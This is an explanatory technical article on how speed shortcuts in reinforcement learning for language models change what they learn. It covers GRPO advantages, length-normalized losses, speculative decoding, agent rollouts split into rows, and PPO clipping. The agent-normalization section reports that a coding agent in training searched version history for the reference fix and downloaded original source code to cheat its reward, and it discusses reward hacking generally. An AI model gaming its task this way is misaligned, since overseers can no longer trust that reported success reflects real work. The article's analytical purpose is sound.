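# How efficiency choices in reinforcement learning change what a language model learns

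## How reinforcement learning updates a language model, and where speed matters

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text and then, usually, to imitate good answers. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and the training program makes the better-rated answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes two main uses: training a model toward human preferences, including preferences about unsafe or dishonest output, and training it on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. DeepSeek-R1 learned its long step-by-step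 reasoning through training on checkable tasks.

Generating those answers takes a lot of computer time, usually more than learning from them does. Engineers therefore take shortcuts, such as capping the length of answers, reusing old ones, skipping prompts that look uninformative, and generating with faster but less exact software. Each shortcut affects the data the model learns from, so it can change the model's behaviour as well as the cost of training. Researchers have mostly published measurements of accuracy, response length and training stability. They have published far fewer of behaviour that matters for safety, such as reward hacking, where a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task.

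### One training step

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, meaning the probability distribution over next tokens that its current weights define. In the standard setup that *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) used as its baseline, a step begins with 32 mathematics problems. An inference engine called the *sampler*, the same kind of software that serves chatbots to users, generates eight responses to each problem, 256 in all. One complete response is a *rollout*, and the eight rollouts for the same problem form a *group*. When the model works as an agent, a rollout is the whole run, including the model's messages, its tool calls and whatever the tools return.

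Each rollout then receives a reward. For mathematics, a checker compares the final answer with the known one and, in the simplest case, gives 1 or 0. For code, the system runs tests. For tasks with no checkable answer, a second model judges the response or predicts which response people would prefer. The system then uses the rewards within a group to compute each rollout's *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse it did than the others.

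A separate program, the *trainer*, uses the rollouts and their advantages to update the weights. It then sends the new weights to the sampler, and the loop starts again with another 32 problems. In a strictly synchronous system, every rollout in the batch has to finish before the update begins, and the update has to finish before any new rollout starts.

### From rewards to a gradient

The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward:

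$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a prompt from the set $D$, $y$ for a response that the policy $\pi_\theta$ produces, and $r$ for the reward. Raising $J$ requires its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights increases it fastest. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the gradient has to come from samples. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard solution. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ turns the gradient of that enormous sum into an average over responses that the policy itself generates:

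$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Each term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the change of weights that would make token $y_t$ more likely at that point in the text. The reward multiplies this term, so a high-scoring response strongly raises the probability of its tokens, while a response that scored zero contributes nothing. Zhou and colleagues point out that the sampler supplies the responses over which the formula averages, and the trainer supplies the gradient terms. The formula assumes that both use the same policy.

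Raw rewards make a noisy signal, so practical methods subtract a baseline from them. This is harmless on average. Token probabilities always sum to one, so upward and downward pushes of equal weight cancel, and any baseline that does not depend on the response drops out of the expected gradient. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes the group's own average as the baseline and then rescales:

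$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the mean reward of its group of $G$, divided by the group's standard deviation. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether or not it affected the result. If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group even though it took as much compute to generate as any other.

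Unlike subtracting a baseline, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much different prompts count. With one success in eight rollouts, the successful rollout gets +2.65; with four in eight, each success gets only +1. Even plain GRPO therefore does not follow the gradient of average reward exactly, so the "intended" objective already contains design choices before anyone tries to speed up training.

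One more quantity is necessary. The policy that generated a rollout may differ from the policy that the trainer is updating, and the *importance ratio* measures the difference token by token:

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. If a token had probability 0.20 when it was sampled and has 0.30 now, the ratio is 1.5. The current policy would produce this token 1.5 times as often as the old one, so the trainer gives it 1.5 times the weight. In GRPO, each token's push is proportional to $\rho_{i,t}A_i$, within limits set by clipping. Training is *on-policy* when the two policies are the same, which makes every ratio 1, and *off-policy* otherwise. Ratios move away from 1 when the trainer makes several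 updates on one batch, when the rollouts come from older weights (policy lag), and when the sampler and the trainer compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights.

### Why generation takes most of the time

Processing a finished text is much faster than producing one. The trainer already has all the tokens of a rollout, so it can process them in parallel. The sampler needs a separate pass through the network for each new token, because each token depends on the ones before it. According to *SortedRL* (2026), sampling is limited mainly by memory bandwidth, because the processor must repeatedly load the model's weights and the stored intermediate results for the preceding text, and it spends much of its time loading this data instead of doing arithmetic.

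Uneven response lengths make the problem worse, because a synchronous system has to wait for the longest responses to finish. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained 14-billion-parameter models on three kinds of task, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per response. Three quarters of the responses ended within roughly 750 to 1,100 tokens, depending on the task, while the longest ran up to the limit. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports a step in which the first processor to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

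*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of 86 works by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), cites earlier figures that put generation at roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of step time. The evidence is better for some of these figures than for others. The 70% comes from Gao and colleagues, who measured 72% for mathematics, 66% for code and 71% for tasks with a model as judge. The 85% comes from training traces that Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected themselves in *Taming the Long-Tail*. One of the survey's two sources for "over 90%" is the paper by Zhou and colleagues, who took the number from the paper on OpenRLHF, another training system, rather than measuring it.

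The survey's own measurements were lower, at 49% of step time on a base workload and 58% on a variant with longer reasoning. Gholipour and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 16 accelerators and recorded the first 60 steps. They matched prompt and response lengths to a week of real traffic on a Microsoft Azure service, where answers tend to be short, and lengthened the responses for the variant. They attribute the gap to response length, which seems right. *History Rhymes* reports a share above 95% once the limit on response length reaches 32,000 tokens.

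Generation can take most of the time even when it has more hardware than training. In a *PEARL* (2026) experiment on software-engineering tasks, generation took 81.8% of the total time despite having four times as many processors as training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a run with 20 machines generating and 8 training, in which the trainer spent 75% of its time waiting for data. Running the two phases at the same time does not remove the imbalance either. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reports one such run in which generating the rollouts took 336 of the 353 seconds in an average step.

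These waits can be long. Hu and colleagues cite a ByteDance run on 128 processors that took 11 days for 385 steps. If generation takes 85% of a step's time, doubling its speed would make the whole step about 1.7 times as fast, while doubling the speed of everything else would make it only about 1.08 times as fast. If generation takes 49%, either change would make the step about 1.3 times as fast. Faster generation therefore helps most where responses are long.

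### Where engineers save time

*Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) breaks learning speed into throughput, the amount of work the system completes per unit of time, multiplied by effectiveness, how much useful signal the model gets from that work. A shortcut that doubles throughput but halves effectiveness leaves learning speed unchanged. It may still change what the model learns, which a measure of learning speed would not show.

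Time savings are available at almost every point in the loop:

- Before generation, engineers can skip prompts that the model always or never solves, or sample fewer rollouts for them.
- While the sampler writes, they can run it at lower numerical precision, or have a cheap model propose tokens for the main model to check.
- They can stop a rollout at a length limit, or pause it and resume it in a later step.
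- They can group requests of similar length, so that short responses do not wait for long ones. Even this can affect learning: Gholipour and colleagues note that the length-sorted batches in *SortedRL* also work as a curriculum, because harder problems tend to produce longer answers.
- They can let generation and training overlap, at the price of some policy lag.
- They can make several updates on each batch. *REVO* (2026), which trains a small model to match a larger one, makes ten, and the share of time spent generating falls from about 70% to about 32%.
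- They can send new weights to the sampler less often. *QwenGyre* (2026) describes a system that may run several training steps between one transfer and the next.

Only some of the choices that affect speed are made to increase it. Three are made for throughput: cutting off long responses, generating with different software from the trainer's, and training on samples from older weights. With unlimited hardware, most teams would have little reason to make them. Selecting which prompts and responses enter a batch is partly a throughput choice. Skipping a prompt before generation saves time, but some selection schemes generate extra rollouts and discard many of them, which takes longer but gives a better signal.

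Dividing the loss by response length is a coding convention for taking an average. It affects speed only indirectly, by changing how long the model's responses become. Clipping is part of the algorithm. It limits how far an update can exploit old samples, so a team can train more than once on a batch that took a lot of compute to generate. The order of prompts, the number of samples per prompt, the sampling temperature (how much randomness the sampler allows) and the cut-off for unlikely tokens are settings of the training recipe. Of these, the number of samples most directly affects compute, since sixteen samples per prompt require about twice as much generation as eight.

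The formula for the loss includes the clipping limit and the length divisor, but a reader can't tell from it that the sampler ran at 8-bit precision or that half the rollouts came from last week's weights. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a production training system, warns that the trainer's record of a rollout can differ from what the policy sampled and corrupt the gradient "without producing any error".

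### Three kinds of claim about a faster method

Papers on faster training nearly always state that quality does not suffer. Gholipour and colleagues distinguish three things this can mean: the method provably keeps the intended objective, the method changes the objective but optimizes the new one correctly, or quality held up when someone ran the method.

Speculative decoding is the clearest example of a speedup that provably preserves the main model's output distribution. A small, fast *draft model* proposes the next several tokens, and the main model processes them all in a single parallel pass, which takes far less time than producing them one by one. In the exact-match version, the main model samples a token at each position from its own distribution. If that token matches the draft, the sampler moves on to the next position. At the first mismatch, it keeps the main model's token, discards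 the rest of the draft, and requests a new one. The output distribution is unchanged even when the draft is bad, because the main model drew every kept token itself, given the same preceding text. A bad draft only wastes time.

A second version accepts drafts more often and gives the same guarantee. Let $p$ be the main model's distribution at some position and $q$ the draft model's. The sampler accepts a drafted token $v$ with probability $\min(1,\,p(v)/q(v))$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that are less likely under $q$ than under $p$, in proportion to the difference, $\max(0,\,p(v)-q(v))$. Suppose the only tokens are A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 under the main model and 0.8 and 0.2 under the draft model. The draft model proposes A 80% of the time, and the sampler accepts three quarters of those proposals, so A comes out with probability 0.6. The rejected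 proposals, which are 20% of the total, all become B. The draft model also proposes B 20% of the time, and the sampler always accepts it, so B comes out with probability 0.4, the same as under the main model.

Hu and colleagues report training more than 1.7 times as fast overall while preserving accuracy, a worthwhile gain but well below those claimed for looser methods. The drafts get worse as training moves the policy away from the draft model, so their system keeps retraining the draft model on processors that would otherwise sit idle. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in the reinforcement learning of a scientific model.

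SPEC-RL, another method, uses the response from the previous pass over the same prompt as the draft. *EfficientRollout* (2026) explains that the guarantee does not strictly hold here, because correct replacement after a rejection requires the full old distribution at that position, and SPEC-RL stores only the tokens and their individual probabilities. Even when speculative decoding is exact, its output follows the main model's probabilities as the sampler computes them. The trainer may compute slightly different probabilities, and speculative decoding does not cause or fix that difference.

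Prompt selection is the clearest example of a correct update for a changed objective. Suppose a team draws hard problems twice as often as they appear in the original collection. In general, if the original distribution of prompts is $d(x)$ and the selection rule keeps prompts in proportion to a weight $w(x)$, training runs on a distribution proportional to $w(x)\,d(x)$. The gradient is correct for this new mixture but not for the original one, which is a defect only if the team wanted to train on the original mixture. The survey also places importance-corrected training on old samples in this class, though it fits less neatly. A full correction over the whole response would recover the original objective on average. In practice, methods use per-token ratios and clip them to reduce noise, and these approximations shift the objective.

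Most papers on selection and on sampler-trainer mismatch make only the weakest claim, that quality held in their experiments. Zhou and colleagues' method, for example, starts more rollouts than it needs, stops when enough have finished, and resumes the unfinished ones later under newer weights, so about 40% of the tokens in a later step can come from older policies. Across twelve comparisons on a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy ranged from 1.6 points below the baseline to 12.8 above it. That is decent evidence that the method is safe for accuracy in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, when rollouts span at most five versions of the weights. Zhou and colleagues leave open what happens beyond five.

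Evidence about how speedups affect learning is patchy. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compare, 50 have a reported gain in execution speed but no measured effect on how efficiently the model learns, and only 12 have figures for both. Quality in these comparisons mostly means accuracy on reasoning tasks, and the survey doesn't cover training for alignment and safety. A proof that a shortcut leaves the distribution of rollouts unchanged avoids this gap, because the shortcut then introduces no bias into anything the model learns from them, including habits that nobody thought to measure. A steady benchmark score is evidence only about what that benchmark measures, so the model may still have become more inclined to game its reward.

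## Dividing the loss by response length

GRPO averages the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, over the tokens of each response, then averages the results over the group of responses. The first average divides by the response's length, so each token counts for less in a longer response. Changing this division often has little effect on benchmark accuracy, but it can greatly change how long the model's answers become, particularly the wrong ones, and long answers slow every later training step.

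### How the divisor got into the code

The division by response length predates GRPO. The published formula for PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, adds up the contributions of a response's tokens without dividing by their number. But in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the code of five open-source PPO implementations and found that all five divided by response length. GRPO's formula then included the division explicitly.

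Liu and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that programmers carried this habit over from pretraining. Pretraining code packs text into fixed-length blocks, so taking the mean over a block always divides by the same number, which keeps the arithmetic numerically stable. In reinforcement learning, the same line of code divides by a different number for each response.

### Three divisors and one example

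Suppose the current policy has just generated the batch, so that every importance ratio is 1. The common rules then differ only in the divisor $d_i$:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{d_i}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

GRPO sets $d_i$ to the response's own length, $|y_i|$. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, divides by the total number of tokens, which is equivalent to setting $d_i$ to the average response length. Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right") uses a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the sampler may generate. Wang and colleagues write Dr. GRPO with no divisor, which changes only the overall size of the gradient.

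Take a group with two correct answers, of 100 and 400 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 100 and 1,000 tokens. Half the answers are correct, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The average length is 400 tokens. If the constant is 2,000, the weight on each token, before the common factor $1/G$, comes to:

| Divisor | Correct, 100 tokens | Correct, 400 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | Long wrong answer's share of all weight |
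|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own length (GRPO) | 0.01 | 0.0025 | −0.01 | −0.001 | 25% |
| Average length (DAPO) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | −0.0025 | −0.0025 | 62.5% |
| Constant (Dr. GRPO) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | 62.5% |

(Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation. Here that would halve all four of its weights and change nothing else.)

Under GRPO, each token of the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short wrong answer gets. The update pushes down the probability of both answers, but it pushes the short one much harder. Because probabilities must sum to one, some of the probability the short wrong answer loses can move to the long one. Among correct answers, GRPO favors the shorter one, since each token of the 100-token answer gets four times the reinforcement of each token of the 400-token answer.

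On average, GRPO makes the same update as a method with no divisor that scores each response $A_i/|y_i|$. In effect, the model trains on an unintended scoring rule that gives correct responses a higher score when they are short and incorrect responses a smaller penalty when they are long. A model can't determine in advance whether its response will be correct, but it can learn to write more on the kinds of problem where it usually fails and less where it usually succeeds.

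The other two rules give every token in the group a weight of the same size. *DAPO* argues that a pattern which raises or lowers the reward should get the same push in a short response as in a long one. The average-length divisor and the constant behave identically within a single group, but they differ between groups or training steps. The formula in *DAPO* takes the token total over one group, so a token would weigh 0.01 in a group whose answers average 100 tokens and 0.0025 in the group above. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule with the total taken over the whole batch, which removes the difference between groups in the same batch.

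Memory limits can also affect the weights, because they restrict how much of a batch the program can process at one time. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, notes that its token average covers only this part, called the local batch. The loss therefore varies slightly with the size of the local batch, even when the full batch stays the same.

Equal weight per token has a drawback, which Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, work out. With $k$ correct answers in a group of $G$, and $N$ tokens in total, the objective under DAPO's rule is proportional to

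$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+-\bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\right)$$

Here $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of the correct and wrong answers, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the average contributions of their tokens, excluding the advantage. In the example the average lengths are 250 and 550, so the wrong answers carry 2.2 times the weight of the correct ones. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) also observes this imbalance and calls it a systematic negative bias.

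Whether "bias" is the right word depends on the goal. If the goal is to raise expected reward, the exact gradient gives every token of a response equal weight, so a long answer contributes more terms. This makes training noisy, because one 1,000-token failure can dominate the gradient from a small group, and which failure gets sampled is partly luck. According to Shen and colleagues, Dr. GRPO reduces length and difficulty bias but increases gradient variance.

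Huang and colleagues propose a compromise that averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, then weights each average by the number of responses in that group. In the example, every correct token would get 0.004 and every wrong one about −0.0018. Correct and wrong answers then have equal total weight, and tokens in a long wrong answer count as much as tokens in a short one.

### What happened when researchers changed the divisor

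Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, and tested both versions on five mathematics benchmarks. Responses grew longer as reward rose under both methods. Once reward gains slowed, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited the length of its responses. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy held up. The results were similar for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had first been trained further on mathematical text. Its accuracy and response length rose together under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO removed much of the extra length.

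Dr. GRPO removes both the length divisor and the division by the standard deviation, so these runs don't isolate the effect of the length divisor. The pattern in the wrong answers still points to the length divisor, because the standard deviation is the same for every answer to a prompt, and dividing by it can't favour a long answer over a short one.

The *DAPO* team reached the same diagnosis within days of Liu and colleagues, working with a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. They noticed that excessively long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, which per-response averaging hardly penalized. Under that rule, response length and entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are, both rose in an unhealthy way. The token average made both steadier but did little for accuracy. As the team added its techniques one after another, the score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition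 problems, rose from 30% to 50%, and the token average raised it from 41% to 42%.

Later tests suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained two small models with the per-response average. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not been fine-tuned, training was unstable and wrong answers grew much longer than correct ones. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, training with the same rule was stable.

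Nohara and colleagues attribute this to how much response lengths vary within a group. During the first ten steps, the standard deviation of length among answers to the same prompt, divided by the mean, was 1.10 for the base model and 0.45 for the other. Between prompts, lengths varied about equally for the two models. Dividing the loss by length weights each response by one over its length, so the weights vary widely when the lengths do. A separate method that averages over each response's tokens in a similar way was also unstable on the base model and stable on the other, which makes the explanation more convincing.

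In the same work, Nohara and colleagues failed to replicate the effect of GFPO, which is meant to shorten responses by training on only the shortest ones in each group. When they kept the 8 shortest of 16, responses grew longer than in the baseline run. They suspect that the filter removed the long wrong answers from training, so the model was never penalized for them. If so, GRPO's divisor would cause a weaker form of the same problem, since it keeps those answers in the batch but shrinks their penalty.

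Neither average is better in every setting. Huang and colleagues compared them on two models and two sets of mathematics problems, and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. With one problem set, Qwen3-1.7B finished at 46.1% with the per-response average and 43.5% with the token average, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished at 31.7% with the per-response average and 32.9% with the token average. With the other set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached a slightly higher peak with the token average than with the per-response average, but finished slightly lower. Their compromise finished highest in three of the four settings, though it led by less than 0.3 points in two of those.

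Their explanation is compatible with Nohara and colleagues' result. The token average does better when lengths vary a lot, and the per-response average does better when lengths vary little but wrong answers are consistently longer than correct ones. This comparison used the version of Qwen3-1.7B that Alibaba had already fine-tuned, and its answers varied much less in length than those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. So a base model and its fine-tuned version may need different averaging rules.

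### When the bias is small, and when it grows

In an ordinary GRPO group, the two halves of the length preference partly offset each other. The advantages sum to zero, and dividing by length makes each response's total weight equal to its advantage, so correct and wrong answers have equal and opposite total weight. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, conclude that the effect on GRPO training is not very significant. That seems right for the average length of all responses, but the preference for length remains among the wrong answers.

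The balance can be lost in GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a variant that clips whole responses. Its clipping removes many more tokens from the update than GRPO's and, with common clipping limits, removes more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and among these the divisor favours short ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with both methods, changing only the loss. Responses grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO, so response length can rise or fall with the same divisor.

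Their remedy multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the divisor. They report accuracy on AIME 2024 up to 2.9% higher than with GSPO for a 7-billion-parameter text model, and up to 6.9% higher for a 30-billion-parameter one. They also found that the training data can reverse the trend. Under unmodified GSPO, responses became much shorter when the model trained only on a mixed set of visual science questions, but became longer when the team added harder mathematics problems.

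The bias also doesn't overturn every GRPO result. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models on only the correct or only the wrong responses. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on only the wrong ones scored 35.0% on AIME 2024, close to the 36.4% from standard training. But with a limit of 8,192 tokens at test time, the model trained on wrong responses lost 5.3 points and the one trained on correct responses lost 3.8. A length bias might well produce such a gap. Mu and colleagues considered this and report that their findings remain robust. Their models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Nohara and colleagues found the per-response average to be stable on the smaller one, which may explain why the bias did little harm.

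### Did longer answers show better reasoning?

The question affects how to interpret the results of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly on a base model. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on and correct its work. Several groups then reported the same growth in smaller models. Some of them used PPO, whose formula has no length divisor, but Liu and colleagues point out that the code of two of these replications did have one. Those two may therefore not be independent confirmation.

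They also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, already showed signs of self-reflection before any reinforcement learning, writing things like "wait" and "Aha" in its solutions. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but responses with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, go further and argue that the growth in length is a side effect of the weighting. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. When the model trained only on its correct answers, wrong answers stayed about as long as correct ones. This shows that training on wrong answers contributes to the growth, but the experiment removed those answers and left the divisor untested. The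 run without the growth also learned less, solving 54% of the test puzzles against 71% for GRPO. (On a 0.5-billion-parameter model the order reversed, 44% against 38%.)

There is decent evidence that the weighting isn't the only thing that affects response length. Responses also lengthened under Dr. GRPO while reward was rising. In the Countdown runs, GRPO's correct answers grew slightly longer, although the divisor by itself favours shorter ones. The reversal that Liu, Yin and colleagues got from harder training problems suggests that models write more when the problems require it.

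The relation between length and accuracy is mixed as well. Nohara and colleagues trained a family of models with length penalties of different strengths. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the best penalized model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the model with no penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Yet in many of their comparisons, a model's most frequent answer was right on more problems as length increased, even where the average score fell. Longer reasoning also made individual attempts more erratic.

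So responses probably grew longer both because longer reasoning earned reward and because wrong answers lengthened under a weak penalty. The first effect should appear while reward is rising, and the second mainly after reward has levelled off. A single curve of average length can't separate the two effects, but plotting correct and wrong answers separately would partly distinguish them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends Dr. GRPO when response length gradually increases but accuracy does not.

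### Agent runs that split into several rows

With agents, it is not obvious what counts as one response. An agent runs inside a harness, the software that manages its tools and context, and a single run may involve dozens of calls to the model. Joining these calls into one long training row avoids recomputing the shared history for each call, but this is safe only if each call's input begins with exactly the tokens of the previous call.

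A rollout often splits into more than one row. The harness passes text between model calls, and the same text can break into tokens in more than one way. In an example from He and colleagues, the model writes "having" as "h" and "aving", and the next call reads it back as "hav" and "ing". A harness may also summarize the earlier conversation or start a subagent with its own history. In one of He and colleagues' coding runs, only 36% of rollouts stayed in a single row, and the average rollout became 2.41 rows.

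Some training systems treat each row as a separate rollout, which first affects the advantages. If a successful run splits into three rows and a failed run stays whole, the average reward is 1/2 when the system counts runs and 3/4 when it counts rows. Before rescaling, counting rows lowers the successful run's advantage from 0.5 to 0.25 and the failed run's from −0.5 to −0.75, even though the agent's behaviour is the same. According to He and colleagues, two of the four comparable systems they examined count runs and two count rows.

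The loss has the same problem. He and colleagues give an example with three runs: A has rows of 50 and 100 tokens, B has three rows of 30, and C has one row of 40. If the advantages are equal in size, the runs' shares of the total weight are:

| Rule | Run A (150 tokens, 2 rows) | Run B (90 tokens, 3 rows) | Run C (40 tokens, 1 row) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each row, then over rows | 33% | 50% | 17% |
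| Average over all tokens | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Average within each run, then over runs | 33% | 33% | 33% |

GRPO's rule, if carried over unchanged, gives run B half the weight because that run happened to split into three pieces. The splits don't affect the weights under the other two rules. He and colleagues prefer the average within each run, because they found that many long failed rows in a batch could make the token average unstable late in training.

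They tested this on a 9-billion-parameter coding agent. Computing advantages by row and averaging the loss over tokens gave a best validation reward of 35.0%. Computing advantages by run, which they consider more principled, lowered it to 33.1%. Averaging the loss within each run as well raised it to 38.2%, and entropy grew more slowly than with run-level advantages alone. These gaps are small. A difference of 3.2 points would be about 13 tasks on a test set of 400, the size of the one they prepared. They did not test averaging the loss within each row, the rule that looks worst in theory. Still, the result suggests that correcting the advantages without correcting the normalization may not help.

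Averaging the loss within each run also brings back the length preference that Dr. GRPO was meant to remove, now across whole runs. Each token in a failed run of 100,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a failed run of 10,000. *ARLArena* (2026), a study of training stability in agents, lists several rules for dividing the loss and describes the choice as a trade-off between fairness to whole runs, the weighting of tokens and control of variance. There may be no rule for agents that does well on all three.

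The preference for short successes could matter for safety, because an agent that copies an answer may well finish sooner than one that works it out. If so, averaging within each run would reinforce each token of the copied solution more strongly than each token of an honest solution with the same reward. This follows from the arithmetic, but nobody has shown it in an experiment. During training, He and colleagues caught their agent searching a project's version history for the reference fix and downloading the original source code. They blocked these routes, and they compared the normalization rules on reward and entropy, not on how often the agent cheated.

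## Clipping updates so that samples can be reused

Generating rollouts is slow, so many teams make several gradient updates on each batch. Each update moves the policy further from the one that generated the batch. Clipping makes the extra updates safer by switching off a token's gradient once the token's probability has moved past a limit. The limits affect how varied the model's answers remain. Researchers disagree about whether clipping can raise a model's test scores when the reward carries no information.

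### The clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced clipping as part of PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, and tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to make several updates on the same samples, but found that doing this with the plain policy gradient often led to destructively large changes. Weighting each token by its importance ratio $\rho$ does not solve the problem, because when a token's advantage $A$ is positive, $\rho A$ keeps growing as the token becomes more likely. Training can therefore keep raising the probability of tokens that happened to score well in one batch.

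PPO therefore maximizes the smaller of two quantities for each token, and GRPO took over the same rule:

$$\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\Big)$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. In PPO the two limits are equal, commonly 0.2, which makes the interval 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a token has a positive advantage and its ratio has risen to 1.3. The second quantity, $1.2A_i$, is then the smaller one, and small changes to the weights don't affect it, so the token's gradient is zero. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 0.8.

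In all other cases, clipping does not remove the gradient. For example, if a token from a successful rollout has become less likely, with a ratio of 0.6, taking the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so the trainer can still raise the token's probability.

If the sampler and the trainer compute the same probabilities, every ratio is 1 on the first update after generation, so clipping would have no effect in a run with one update per batch. *DAPO* sampled 16 responses to each of 512 problems and trained on these 8,192 responses in portions of 512, making 16 updates per batch. Each response was used only once, but the weights had already changed 15 times before the last portion. PPO instead makes several passes over the same samples.

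A token's probability ratio can still move past the clipping limit. The trainer computes the ratio before it takes a step, so one large step can move it from 1.1 to 1.5. Past the limit, the token's own gradient is zero, so clipping does not pull the ratio back. Updates for other tokens can keep moving it because all tokens share the same weights, and so can the momentum that common optimizers carry over from earlier steps.

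Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with a clipping limit of 0.2, 0.76 with a limit of 0.1, and 0.70 with a limit of 0.3. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the policy far worse than random. Replacing clipping with a penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy, which also keeps the new policy close to the old one, gave averages between 0.62 and 0.74. On these tasks, then, keeping updates small made a large difference to the score, much larger than the choice of method.

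The networks in those experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units, and their actions were movements of a robot's joints. The limit of 0.2 used in language-model training comes from this work, even though a language model's action is to choose one token from a vocabulary of many thousands.

### Rare tokens reach the limit first

The limits apply to a ratio, so the absolute change they allow depends on how likely the token was to begin with:

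| Probability when sampled | Positive advantage, limit 0.2: gradient stops above | Positive advantage, limit 0.28: gradient stops above | Negative advantage, limit 0.2: gradient stops below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | never | never | 0.72 |

The upper limit never affects a token with probability 0.9, because its probability would have to pass 1.08. A token with probability 0.01 loses its gradient once it rises above 0.012. If it stopped exactly at the limit in every batch, it would need 22 batches to climb from 0.01 to 0.5, even with a positive advantage each time.

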